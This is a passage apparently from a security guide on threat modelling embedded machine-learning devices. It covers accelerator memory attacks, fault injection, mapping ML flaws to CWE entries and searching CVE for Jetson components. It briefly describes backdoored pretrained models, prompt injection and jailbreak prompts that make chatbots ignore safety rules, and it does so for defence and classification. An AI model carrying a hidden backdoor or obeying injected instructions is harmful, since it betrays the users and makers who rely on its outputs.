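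Repeated hash checks use fewer resources but leave the memory unchecked in between. IoTCloak, a system that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, combines hashes with a processor feature that reports any attempt to write to protected memory. That feature stops malicious software, but it would not detect a pulse that flips a memory cell directly.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair small errors. It is worth having, although The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that overcame it on a workstation graphics card and gained full control of the computer. Encryption with integrity checks can protect weights in a separate memory chip against reading, changes and replay, but not once they are inside the accelerator. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) explains that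 the checks add memory traffic and delay.

### When the accelerator reaches memory for the wrong program

An accelerator often fetches its data from the memory that all the programs on a device share. The operating system gives each program a page table, which lists the memory it may use, and the main processor blocks any access outside it. The accelerator may not have a separate list for each program. If it doesn't, a program can use the accelerator to read another program's memory, which it couldn't read directly. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack because a component with wide access uses that access on behalf of a program that lacks it. The closest EMB3D entry is TID-107.

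In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined seven accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six. They estimate that it affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are tracked as CVE-2025-66425. The attacker needs to run a program that is allowed to use the accelerator, but does not need physical access to the device.

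In the talk *Speed Kills*, Danduri traces the problem to choices that make inference faster. Programs write commands for the accelerator directly into shared memory to avoid going through the operating system. The accelerator uses one page table for all programs and has no record of which program sent a command. One program can access another's memory even if it can't access the operating system's.

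How serious this threat is depends on what else runs on the device. If a street camera runs customers' apps beside the maker's detector, a hostile app could copy the detector's weights or overwrite a result. A heart monitor that runs a single program on a bare microcontroller has no other programs to protect. Many products fall between these two cases. An attacker who takes over a camera's web server, for instance through a buffer overflow, normally gets only that server's rights, but could use the accelerator to reach the rest of the device.

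The driver could check every address in a command before passing it on, though vendors may first have to disclose how their closed software builds the commands. Alternatively, the accelerator could have the main processor validate an access before it goes ahead. Danduri and Machiry tested this on-demand validation in a simulator and measured an overhead of about 15%. If that overhead applied to the camera's full 25 milliseconds per frame, each frame would take about 29 milliseconds, still within the 33-millisecond deadline.

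Many larger chips have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory a device may reach, but it helps only if the limits are tight. In *GPUBreach* (2026), an attack on desktop and server graphics processors, the IOMMU confined the compromised processor to memory that belonged to its driver. The attacker altered data there to trigger bugs in the driver and gained the ability to write to the operating system's memory. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for phones, switches the accelerator between a protected and an ordinary mode. In protected mode, the accelerator can reach only protected memory, and the ordinary operating system cannot reach the accelerator.

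A trusted execution environment does not automatically confine every component that can access memory. *Sockeye* (2025), a tool that checks chip designs against their reference manuals, found two examples. In the ASPEED AST 2600, a chip that manages servers, the network adapter always counts as trusted and can read and write protected memory. On the Pico 2, a microcontroller board, ordinary privileged software can set the security level of the memory-copying engine and so bypass the isolation. A maker should check the rights of every component that can access memory, including the accelerator, instead of relying on the chip's list of security features.

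Checks by the operating system fail if the attacker controls the operating system. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) addresses this threat with a hardware gate between the processor and the accelerator. Normally, the processor writes a job into the accelerator's registers piece by piece, including the addresses of the inputs, weights and results, and the accelerator runs whatever the registers contain. In *WADJET*, a separate board encrypts and authenticates each complete job and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job before releasing any part of it, and rejects any job whose sequence number it has already accepted.

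El-Hadedy tested the gate on a Zynq-7020, a chip that combines a processor with an FPGA, while the chip ran a language model. The gate let through all 21,000 jobs with a valid approval and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had changed or sent a second time. It added a small delay of about 10 microseconds per job, or roughly 2 milliseconds for one pass of the model, which consists of 210 jobs. However, the maker needs an FPGA and a trusted second board. The gate also checks only where the accelerator reads and writes, so an attacker who changes the weights at an approved address still succeeds.

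### What researchers have tried on real chips

In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 2 of the 17 attack papers and 3 of the 44 defence papers concern physical attacks. The two attacks used the graphics processor's running times and the shared cache, so none of the 17 papers injected a fault or read secrets from power use. One of the defences, GuardiaNN, keeps sensitive data encrypted in external memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The review does not separate tests on real devices from other tests, because it also accepted papers that used standard benchmarks or data sets. But it covers a study of more than 200,000 Android apps, in which methods for extracting models from memory or through side channels worked on test systems but often failed on real apps.

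The review's search terms explain part of the gap. A paper had to contain a phrase such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", so the search could miss papers that use other terms, such as Hommes and colleagues' "embedded neural networks". Of the 17 earlier fault experiments that Hommes and colleagues list, 12 used microcontrollers, four used FPGAs and one used a commercial accelerator. The Cortex-M4 is especially well studied, with several fault experiments and the membership test on the STM32F3. Kurian and colleagues measured their defence on real chips, as did El-Hadedy, but the 15% overhead of the confused-deputy defence comes from simulation.

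For a product with a Cortex-M4, a team can therefore classify attacks that use faults or power measurement as proofs of concept in EMB3D's sense. There is less published evidence for most commercial accelerators, but that is a weak reason to rate the threat as low, because the number of published attacks on a chip depends partly on how many researchers have bought one.

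## Assigning a weakness type from CWE

Each threat on the team's list describes something an attacker might do. The team now has to name the flaw that makes the attack possible and find the matching CWE entry. The entry usually suggests ways to prevent and detect the flaw, and the team can search CVE for the entry's number.

The same attack method can exploit different flaws. Suppose one intruder wears a jacket that hides people from the robot arm's camera, and another holds up a poster that makes the detector report thousands of phantom objects and so respond too late. Both intruders computed their patterns from a copy of the model. But the poster works because nothing limits how many detection boxes the merging code has to compare. That flaw is CWE-407, "Inefficient Algorithmic Complexity", and it has nothing to do with machine learning. A team that files both threats under "adversarial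 example" may retrain the model when a cap on the number of boxes would have prevented the delay.

The same confusion arises with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* (2024) treats it as an attack that exploits many weaknesses. If a product runs the model's output as code, for example, the weakness is code injection (CWE-94). If the product fails to escape special characters in the output, the weakness is CWE-116.

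### Choosing the right level

CWE sorts weaknesses into four levels by how many aspects of a flaw each entry specifies, such as the faulty behaviour, the affected resource and the technology or programming language.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A broad type of mistake that covers all the entries below it | CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure |
| Class | One or two aspects, usually for any language or technology | CWE-1384, Improper Handling of Physical or Environmental Conditions |
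| Base | Two or three aspects, enough to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent the flaw | CWE-1247, Improper Protection Against Voltage and Clock Glitches |
| Variant | Three to five aspects, typically for one language or technology | CWE-1255, Comparison Logic is Vulnerable to Power Side-Channel Attacks |

A base or variant entry is usually the most useful because a developer can act on it. The notes in MITRE's *Improper Protection Against Voltage and Clock Glitches* recommend the base level for root causes but warn against forcing a flaw into a specific entry that doesn't fit.

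MITRE forbids using CWE's views, or its groupings of related entries, as a vulnerability's weakness type. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (2026) is one of these groupings, and MITRE expects people to misuse it. A developer who reads "specific to AI" in a report doesn't know what to repair. MITRE advises analysts to ask whether the flaw is unique to AI or is a general software weakness in an AI product. If it is unique to AI, a class or even a pillar may be the best available choice.

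Some threats need more than one CWE number. In a chain, for example, one weakness leads to the next. MITRE's *Improper Protection against Electromagnetic Fault Injection (EM-FI)* gives the example of a microcontroller without protection against faults (CWE-1319). A fault makes it set up its memory bus incorrectly (CWE-1419), which leaves the product unprotected.

### The AI view

In April 2026, version 4.20 of CWE added a view for AI, numbered CWE-1448. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (2026) selects 17 of the 944 weaknesses that CWE had at the time. Thirteen are general software weaknesses that often occur in AI products, and four are specific to AI:

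| Entry | Flaw | Models concerned | Use as a weakness type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong classification | Image and speech recognition, automated cyber defence, chatbots | Allowed with review |
| CWE-1426 | The product does not properly check what a generative model produces | Generative | Discouraged |
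| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in which a language model cannot tell the user's text from the developer's instructions | Language models | Allowed |
| CWE-1434 | The settings of a generative model lead to too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Generative | Allowed |

All of these weaknesses except CWE-1039 concern generative models, so they would apply to a robot that answers questions with a small onboard language model, but not to the person detector or the heart monitor.

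Two of the CWE entries for generative models describe flaws that a classifier can also have. MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters*, CWE-1434, gives the example of a coding assistant with too high a "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is. The person detector has a comparable setting, its threshold of 0.50. If the maker raised it to 0.95 to avoid false alarms, the camera would miss many people, but CWE-1434 would not cover this because the detector generates nothing. The analyst would have to use one of the entry's parents, such as CWE-440, "Expected Behavior Violation". The other entry, CWE-1426, covers failure to check a model's output, but only for generative models. It would therefore exclude code that accepts a detector's output even when a person in the middle of the picture seems to vanish between two frames. MITRE could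 close both gaps by rewording the entries.

The 13 general weaknesses reflect AI products that run on servers or in web browsers. They include cross-site scripting (CWE-79), server-side request forgery (CWE-918) and a flaw in the templates that generate web pages (CWE-1336). A camera with a settings web page may have some of these. But the view omits all memory errors, including CWE-121, although a model loader written in C can easily have one. It also omits missing signature checks, the flaw behind the heart monitor's unsigned model, and all hardware weaknesses. A device maker can use the view as a checklist for the phone app and the cloud service, but needs the whole of CWE for the device.

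Developers of language-model products already use the new entries. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the latest from October 2026. CWE-1039 has been in the catalogue since 2018, but the records filed under it can be misleading. For example, one GCVE record under CWE-1039 describes a 2023 flaw that let attackers bypass the Snort detection engine in Cisco products. Snort inspects network traffic and has traditionally relied on hand-written rules, so a camera maker can learn very little from this record.

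### What version 5.0 changed

CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, changed how entries describe a weakness, but MITRE has only begun to use the new development phases for AI and hardware. CWE-1434 now lists one countermeasure under the phase "Fine-tuning (AI)", but it still lists mistakes made during training under "Build and Compilation", a phase of ordinary software development.

Entries can also state their dimensions, the aspects that distinguish them from other entries. A new relationship, "Overlaps", links weaknesses that have some cases in common. It would suit CWE-1039 and CWE-1427, because MITRE's description of CWE-1039 also includes prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules.

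The release added 16 weaknesses. MITRE highlighted CWE-1461, "Hardware Simulation/Synthesis Mismatch", which covers security-relevant differences between a simulated chip design and the circuit that tools produce from it. Quantisation creates a very similar gap between the model that the maker tested and the one in the device, but the April AI view had no entry for it.

CWE-1434 remains in the same two AI groupings. A team working from a copy of the April view should still check the 16 additions and the view's current members before recording a gap. MITRE also published version 4.21 for tools that cannot yet read the new format, so the team should note the version beside each number.

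### The hardware weaknesses

CWE's hardware entries fill some of the gaps in the AI view, although their authors mainly had other assets in mind.

The closest entry for side channels is CWE-1300, MITRE's *Improper Protection of Physical Side Channels*, which covers any device that reveals sensitive information through its power consumption, radiation or sound. This wording is broad enough to include a model's weights, but the examples are a phone that checks a PIN digit by digit, a security key for logging in, and a circuit for RSA decryption. Of the two countermeasures, shielding helps whatever the chip computes, but masking cryptographic algorithms does nothing for a neural network on the same chip. MITRE also recommends a standard leakage test designed for AES encryption, though it warns against relying on such tests alone. Kurian and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the Edge TPU,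 so this recommendation applies well to machine-learning devices.

Three CWE entries deal with faults. CWE-1247 covers changes to the voltage or clock. Its example is a device that checks the signature of its firmware at boot, where a well-timed glitch makes it accept a forged version. CWE-1319 covers electromagnetic pulses, and in that entry MITRE mentions secure boot, locked debugging ports, program flow and random-number generators. CWE-1332, *Improper Handling of Faults that Lead to Instruction Skips*, covers a processor that skips security-critical instructions. Its example is a smart card that gives out its credentials after a wrong PIN.

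Recent vulnerability reports have the same focus. In August 2026 the chip maker Microchip reported that voltage and clock glitches could defeat protections in its SAMA5D4 embedded processor. The summary in vuln.today's *Improper Protection Against Voltage and Clock Glitches* lists secure boot, cryptographic keys and privileges as at risk. The glitches could also affect a model running on the processor, but the model's owner would have to infer this.

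The examples in a CWE entry affect what a maker protects. For CWE-1247, MITRE suggests redundancy in security-sensitive code, for instance where the device performs checks. An engineer who applies this to the camera would probably repeat the signature check at boot but not the inference, which runs 30 times a second for years and where a fault can keep the robot arm moving.

### Four cases

The following four threats show how far the entries reach:

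| Threat | Weakness | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A model file runs an attacker's code when the device loads it | CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data (base) | Close |
| A patch or jacket hides a person from the detector | CWE-1039 (class) | Correct but broad |
| A pretrained model contains a backdoor | CWE-1357, Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component (class), for the decision to use it | Nothing for the backdoor itself |
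| A fault flips a bit in a weight | CWE-1247 or CWE-1319 (base), depending on the method | Right kind of flaw, written for other assets |

CWE-502 fits the malicious model file because the loader rebuilds objects from a file without checking that the result is valid. The mistake is in the loader and exists before anyone writes a malicious file. CWE-94 ("Code injection") fits less well, even though the attacker's code does run, because it covers products that assemble code from outside input, and the loader was only meant to read data.

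Some malicious files load correctly but contain bad weights. CWE-502 would then be wrong, because the loader worked as intended. The flaw is that the device accepted the file without checking where it came from. CWE-494, "Download of Code Without Integrity Check", almost fits, except that weights are not code in the usual sense. An analyst who objects to calling weights code can choose the class CWE-345, "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity". CWE-494 seems the better choice, because it leads directly to the right repair, a signature, and because altered weights change what the device does just as altered code would.

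**The adversarial patch.** MITRE's full title for CWE-1039 is *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*. One of its examples is an attacker who alters road signs or markings to mislead a driverless car, which is close to the jacket. The description requires the model to detect "a different, incorrect concept", and a detector that misses a person detects nothing, but this mismatch is too minor to justify rejecting the entry.

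CWE-1039 is a class with no base-level entries below it, so it gives little detail about what went wrong in a particular camera. MITRE asks analysts to look for the original mistake first and accepts CWE-1039 if they find nothing better. The team should therefore add a sentence describing the specific weakness, such as "the training images contained few people in patterned clothes" or "nothing except the detector can stop the arm". The team can test and fix each of these weaknesses separately.

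The countermeasures under CWE-1039 also need some care. MITRE suggests compressing the model, but in experiments by Huckelberry and colleagues, the 8-bit models lost about as much accuracy under attack as the uncompressed ones. MITRE also suggests making the output less detailed, but the same researchers copied a model using only its final answers. A more useful suggestion for the camera is a fallback that takes over when the model's confidence is unusually low, although a good adversarial patch may leave that confidence high. The entry's title mentions "handling" as well as detection, so a light curtain in front of the arm would count as a remedy even if the model remained easy to fool.

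Assigning CWE-1039 to a poisoned pretrained model would lead the maker to the wrong remedies. Adversarial training, one of the main remedies under CWE-1039, may not remove a trigger that nobody has found. The entry seems to fit because a trigger also makes the model give a wrong answer, and MITRE names inadequate training data as one cause of the weakness.

"Embedded Malicious Code" (CWE-506) describes the attacker's intention well, but the model file contains no malicious code. The camera maker's avoidable mistake was building a product on a model from a source it had no good reason to trust. CWE-1357 describes that mistake and points the maker towards checking its suppliers. Neither CWE-1357 nor any of the four AI-specific entries describes the hidden behaviour in the weights. The team should write "no fitting entry" for that part, so that a later reader does not take CWE-1357 as proof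 that someone tested the model for backdoors.

The CWE entry for a flipped weight depends on how the attacker causes the fault. CWE-1247 fits a voltage pulse, and CWE-1319 fits an electromagnetic pulse. CWE-1332 does not quite fit, because the processor executes every instruction correctly and only the number it works on is wrong. If software can lower the chip's voltage far enough to cause faults, MITRE refers analysts to CWE-1256, which covers hardware controls that ordinary programs should not be able to reach.

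The same unprotected weight can receive several CWE numbers, although one repair, such as error-correcting memory, might help in every case. The team should list each number that applies and write "weights in working memory" beside it. It also has to choose among the countermeasures. Error-correcting codes and repeated calculations, which MITRE suggests for CWE-1319, can catch a wrong weight or a wrong result. Checks on the order in which the program runs would miss the fault, which does not change that order.

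### Are these weaknesses or attacks?

These cases are difficult partly because people disagree about what belongs in CWE. In a note on research gaps attached to the AI view, MITRE admits that it is still hard to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. Its AI working group has discussed this many times, and most recent research has dealt with attacks or how AI systems work.

MITRE leans towards treating learned behaviour like any other behaviour. Most CWE entries describe something insecure that a product does, and it makes no difference to the victim whether the behaviour comes from the design, the code, a setting or training data. MITRE adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities turn out to be ordinary software flaws. It cites a talk by Jonathan Spring of CISA, "AI Systems Are Software Systems".

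In a 2024 blog post, Cisco pointed out that, unlike traditional software, AI systems generally do not separate control from data, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify and manage. Every pixel that enters a neural network is supposed to influence the answer, so an analyst cannot look for the place where data influenced something it shouldn't.

Assigning a CWE type depends largely on whether a weakness must result from a mistake. MITRE's general definition requires only a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, so a detector that patterned jackets can fool clearly qualifies. MITRE applies a stricter test to electromagnetic faults, which CWE-1319 covers. In a maintenance note, it calls the entry "attack-oriented" and says it may not be a weakness, because it is unclear whether any design mistake makes such attacks possible. MITRE may rewrite the entry, withdraw it or move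 the subject to CAPEC, its catalogue of attack patterns. The new list of dimensions for CWE-1319 includes one called "Attack", but no asset or resource.

CWE-1039 is also doubtful by this stricter test, because nobody knows how to train a useful detector that no adversarial example can fool, whereas a competent programmer can avoid a buffer overflow. An entry that applies to every image classifier also does not help a buyer choose between two cameras. A team could reasonably treat adversarial examples as an attack, record them under ATLAS and leave the CWE column empty.

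That would go too far, because the maker still chose how widely to test the detector and whether a single model's answer was enough to keep a dangerous machine running. "The product relies on one learned classifier for a safety decision, without an independent check" describes a mistake without mentioning an attack, and a reviewer could find it in the design documents. CWE could list it as a base-level weakness under CWE-1039. The cross-domain group that MITRE set up in September 2026, which covers software, hardware and AI, would be a natural place to propose it.

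## Searching CVE for known vulnerabilities, and what it leaves out

CWE helps a team find flaws in its own design. The parts it bought or downloaded may also contain known flaws, which the team can look up in CVE. It has to search for each component by name and version. Searching for the product's name rarely helps, because a new camera has no records yet and other companies wrote most of its software.

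Suppose the camera above the robot arm is built on one of Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers and runs version 36.4 of Jetson Linux.

### One search for each component

Jetson Linux is a board support package, the software that a chip maker supplies so that an operating system can run on its hardware. It includes the startup code, the kernel and the drivers. On 31 March 2026, Nvidia disclosed three flaws in Jetson Linux.

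CVE-2026-24154 is in the startup code and may let someone with physical access run their own commands. In CVE-2026-24153, the startup code fails to disable nvluks, a program that helps unlock the encrypted disk. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency team, gives this flaw a severity of 5.2 out of 10. But the flaw may disclose data, so it could matter more than CVE-2026-24154 to a maker that keeps its model on the encrypted disk. CVE-2026-24148 is an insecure default setting. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026), an entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), it can expose encrypted data on devices that share a machine ID. If a maker copied one disk image to every camera it sold, all of them might share an ID.

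Kernel security notices are long, and much of their content does not apply to any one product. Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026), a September notice for Nvidia systems, lists fixes to 15 parts of the Linux kernel. Two of these are file systems for groups of servers, which a camera does not need. Another is the driver for the memory controller in Nvidia's Tegra chips, the family that includes the Jetson, and it deserves attention because the accelerator shares that memory. The team should check each fix against the features in its own kernel. Version numbers are not enough, because suppliers often copy a single fix into an older kernel.

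For the accelerator driver, the team can start with CVE-2025-66425, the confused deputy flaw that Danduri and Machiry found, and ask the chip maker whether its driver has it. The inference runtime on a Jetson is often TensorRT, which Nvidia tells users to update to version 10.16.1 in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) for May. A camera may contain its own copy of TensorRT, which an update of Jetson Linux would not replace.

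The search should also cover tools that never reach the device. VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* lists Nvidia's fixes from March 2026. One is for Model Optimizer, which compresses trained models. Several are for the training software Megatron-LM, including fixes for flaws in how it loads quantisation settings and saved models. An attacker who exploits such a flaw on the maker's computer could change the detector before the maker signs it.

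### Reading one record

Nvidia is a CVE numbering authority and writes the records for its own products. The table covers the main fields of the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026).

| Field | Content | What it means for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Nvidia reserved the number on 21 January 2026 and published the record on 31 March | Nvidia probably knew of the flaw weeks before its customers did |
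| Weakness type | CWE-78, OS command injection | The startup code lets outside text become part of a command |
| Affected versions | Jetson Linux before 35.6.4, before 36.5 in the 36 series, and 38.2 | Version 36.4 has the flaw, and 36.5 corrects it |
| Description | An attacker with physical access but no privileges can inject command-line arguments | The attacker needs the camera in hand but no password |
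| Impact | Running code, gaining privileges, denial of service, changing and disclosing data | The attacker could copy the weights or lower the chance of an alarm |
| CISA's assessment | No known exploitation, not automatable, total technical impact | A mass attack is unlikely, but the attacker gains full control of a single camera |
| References | Nvidia's bulletin and two pages that repeat the record | Only the bulletin can add anything |

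Nothing in the record mentions a neural network, so the team has to work out the effect on the model itself.

This flaw probably has a CVE number because the CVE Program makes an exception for physical attacks that a product is meant to resist. But someone who reads the weights from an unprotected memory chip exploits no flaw that CVE would list. A device with no physical protection could even have fewer CVE records than a well-protected one, because it has no protection to bypass.

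Nvidia wrote the affected versions as phrases, such as "All versions prior to 35.6.4", which a program that compares version numbers may not understand. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) shows that NIST's analysts converted the phrases into three entries with exact version limits and added 17 hardware models in a standard format that programs can match. They also judged the flaw's effects to be more contained than Nvidia did, which lowers its severity from 7.6 ("high") to 6.8 ("medium"). A team that reads only the records rated "high" could therefore miss this one if it uses NIST's score.

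### Why a search can miss a published flaw

After reading the record, the camera's maker would update to version 36.5. But on 3 September 2026 the security firm ONEKEY published a related flaw in 36.5.0 and other versions that had fixed the March flaw, including 35.6.4. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* says ONEKEY reported it to Nvidia on 20 May and Nvidia reproduced it by 17 June. Version 36.5.2 corrects it, but one series of Jetson Linux had no correction when the advisory came out. The flaw also had no CVE number that day, so a search of CVE would have made the updated camera look safe from this kind of attack. The maker would have needed to follow the researchers' publications as well.

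Searches can also miss flaws whose descriptions are vague. Isaac GR00T is Nvidia's model and software for humanoid robots. GCVE (2025) describes CVE-2025-23296, from August 2025, as a code injection flaw in "a Python component" and files it under CWE-94. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), which apparently concerns the same flaw, explains that a class named TorchSerializer rebuilds objects from data without checking them, so an attacker on the network can run code with full rights and without logging in. CWE-502 covers this mistake, but a search of CVE for that number or for "deserialization" would miss Nvidia's record.

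The record does not give a version number either. It covers every copy of the software that lacks commit 9ca97e1. A robot maker that copied the software into its own product a year earlier has to look through the history of that copy to see whether it includes the commit.

Two more GR00T flaws followed on 18 November 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) and *CVE-2025-33184* (2025) give identical descriptions, so readers cannot use them to tell the flaws apart. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025120505* (2025) places CVE-2025-33183 in TorchSerializer, the class corrected in August, so either that correction was incomplete or the class had another flaw. In both cases, a robot maker has good reason to stop using TorchSerializer for external data.

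Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described the same difficulty from the buyer's side at a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products contain a flawed component. Olandt recommended recording a standard address for each component's source in the software bill of materials, the list of everything a product contains. For the camera, this list should include the runtime, the model-loading code and the exact code change at which the maker copied each.

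NIST used to reduce this problem by trying to analyse every new record. In April 2026 it announced that it would instead choose which records to analyse based on risk, because their number had grown too fast. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST moved unanalysed records dated before 1 March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled", with some exceptions. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the numbering authority has given one. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis of a particular record.

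Harold Booth of NIST said that month that the backlog kept growing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). It has probably become harder to manage since. The engineer Jerry Gamblin forecast about 70,000 new records for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and Epoch AI's count had far exceeded that by early December. NIST analysed the March Jetson flaws on 3 April, less than two weeks before Booth spoke. A similar record today might give its affected versions only as phrases, and a program that relies on NIST's data would then not find it. A device maker should therefore read its suppliers' bulletins directly and use the NVD as a second check.

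### Should a flaw in a model have a number?

All these flaws are in ordinary software. People disagree about whether CVE should also list flaws in what a model has learned, and the CVE Program has not settled the question. Its AI working group surveyed opinion on when to assign CVE numbers, and in January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed". The group published a post on the subject on 18 February (CVE Program, 2025), and by October it had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2025) records the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and flaws in loading models, and largely left out errors like those a person detector makes.

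Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends a similar position in more detail. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes an attacker's text to its database as a command, the flaw is in the website, although the stolen data comes out of the database. In the same way, Nvidia argues, a model that misreads an altered image is only doing inference as designed. The application around it should have controlled access or detected the attack. Nvidia proposes two tests for whether a model itself should get a number:

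- **Function:** Did the model fail at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
- **Specificity:** Is the problem particular to this model, so that a number would help users identify and repair it?

Nvidia thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Anyone with unlimited access can copy a model or search for adversarial examples, so giving each model a CVE number would only restate that machine learning has these problems. Nvidia accepts one exception: deliberately poisoned training data that puts a reproducible backdoor into specific weights. People can identify and avoid those weights, though Nvidia thinks supply-chain controls would often work better.

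OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in its policy of 20 November 2025. It generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, including those that users have to correct themselves, but not to flaws on its own servers. It excludes the behaviour of its models, such as hallucinations and responses to "jailbreak" prompts, and asks people to report these through other channels. The distinction between servers and distributed software is sensible, since users can do nothing about a flaw that OpenAI repairs on its own machines. The same reasoning supports assigning numbers to flaws in embedded models, because the maker has distributed the weights to thousands of owners, each of whom has to install a new model or protect the machine in some other way.

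Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that security teams need shared identifiers for backdoored models and poisoned data sets, and that existing systems such as CVE are the quickest way to introduce them. Without a common name, two companies that find the same bad model cannot easily tell that it is the same one. Palo Alto Networks says that such models fall outside CVE's traditional scope. The CVE Program's rules are less strict, because they allow a numbering authority to treat a product that someone has made malicious, for instance with a backdoor, as a vulnerability. So Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks are fairly close on backdoors, but they differ more on models that nobody has tampered with.

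### One patch against every camera

A researcher could publish a printed pattern that hides its wearer from this kind of detector in the camera above the robot arm. The pattern would work on every camera sold.

Whether the detector fails Nvidia's test of function depends on what its function is. If its function is to detect people, it has failed, and the failure violates the integrity of an output on which someone's safety depends. If its function were only to compute whatever output its weights produce, it would not have failed, but no model could fail the test, even one with a backdoor, and Nvidia's exception would make no sense.

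The flaw's specificity is another reason to assign it a CVE number. All detectors make some errors that an attacker could exploit, but this pattern defeats a particular set of weights. If it fails on other versions of the detector, as patterns did in the EVADE tests, owners can check the model's version to see whether their camera is at risk, and new weights may correct the flaw. If the pattern worked on most detectors on the market, Nvidia would have a stronger argument that a CVE number adds little.

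Nvidia could correctly reply that the real flaw is in the application, because the camera maker let one model decide whether a dangerous machine keeps moving. A team would record that weakness under CWE-1039. But this is no reason to withhold a CVE number. A CVE record has to name a product and its versions, and the maker can list the camera and its firmware without deciding whether a set of weights is a product.

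A rule about detection is a bigger obstacle. Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, evading detection was normally not a vulnerability, except when a product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The camera could have fallen under that exception if its maker advertised that it detects people. Under the version in force since 25 August 2026, bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule mentions detection alongside measures that block exploits, so it was probably meant for products such as virus scanners. Still, a numbering authority could apply it to the camera, since every object detector is imperfect.

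Other rules support assigning a number. Numbering authorities should assign one if a vulnerability could cause significant harm or if people other than the supplier have to act, and both conditions apply to the patch. They should assign one even if no fix exists, or if they cannot reach a clear decision. They should also normally accept a supplier's judgement that its product has a vulnerability, so the camera's maker could probably settle the question by declaring one.

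Attackers can compute new patterns indefinitely, so CVE cannot number them all, but a record could instead describe the condition, for instance that firmware version 3 fails to detect people who wear a certain kind of printed pattern. If retraining stops the published pattern but not a similar one, the rules let the authority either keep the old number or assign a new one.

The scheme works less well if twelve makers sell cameras with the same detector. Products that share vulnerable code must share a CVE number, while products that do not, or might not, should get separate ones. It is unclear whether weights count as code. Twelve separate numbers would hide that all the cameras have the same problem, and an owner of one brand might not hear of a test on another. This is a good reason to give the model its own identifier, as Palo Alto Networks wants for backdoored models, and to include that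 identifier in each camera's record.

On balance, an adversarial patch that reliably defeats a safety camera should get a CVE number, but a general statement that a detector is vulnerable to adversarial examples should not, because it gives the owner nothing to check.

### How few records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) measured how many such vulnerabilities reach the CVE list, using about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Several AI agents sorted the records into three categories with an actor-critic method, in which one agent proposes a category and another criticises the choice.

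| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, such as in libraries | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Flaws that involve an attack on a model's behaviour or data | 0.52% | 670 |
| Relevant to AI in total | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The agents then matched the adversarial records to the list of attacks that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's categories had little coverage. NIST's list also includes attacks on generative AI, so some of the 670 records may not concern models like the person detector.

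The shares are so small that sorting errors could change them a great deal. If the agents wrongly put one ordinary record in 200 into the adversarial category, they would produce about 640 false cases. They could also miss relevant records, because many descriptions are as brief as those for GR00T. Maugeri recommends that future studies read the full advisories and use more capable language models.

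Even a perfect count would measure only what people report and numbering authorities accept. A researcher who defeats a detector usually writes a paper and may never contact a numbering authority. OpenAI's policy excludes model behaviour. The low share is therefore weak evidence that attacks on models are rare, and a team should not use 0.52% to estimate how likely one is.

If people underreport all kinds of flaws about equally, the supply-chain and adversarial shares may still show roughly where the problems are. But the comparison is misleading if flaws in models are much less likely to get a CVE number than flaws in libraries, which Nvidia's arguments and OpenAI's policy make quite plausible. In that case, a maker that followed Maugeri's figures and split its testing budget two to one in favour of libraries would be copying reporting habits.

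### A broader definition in European law

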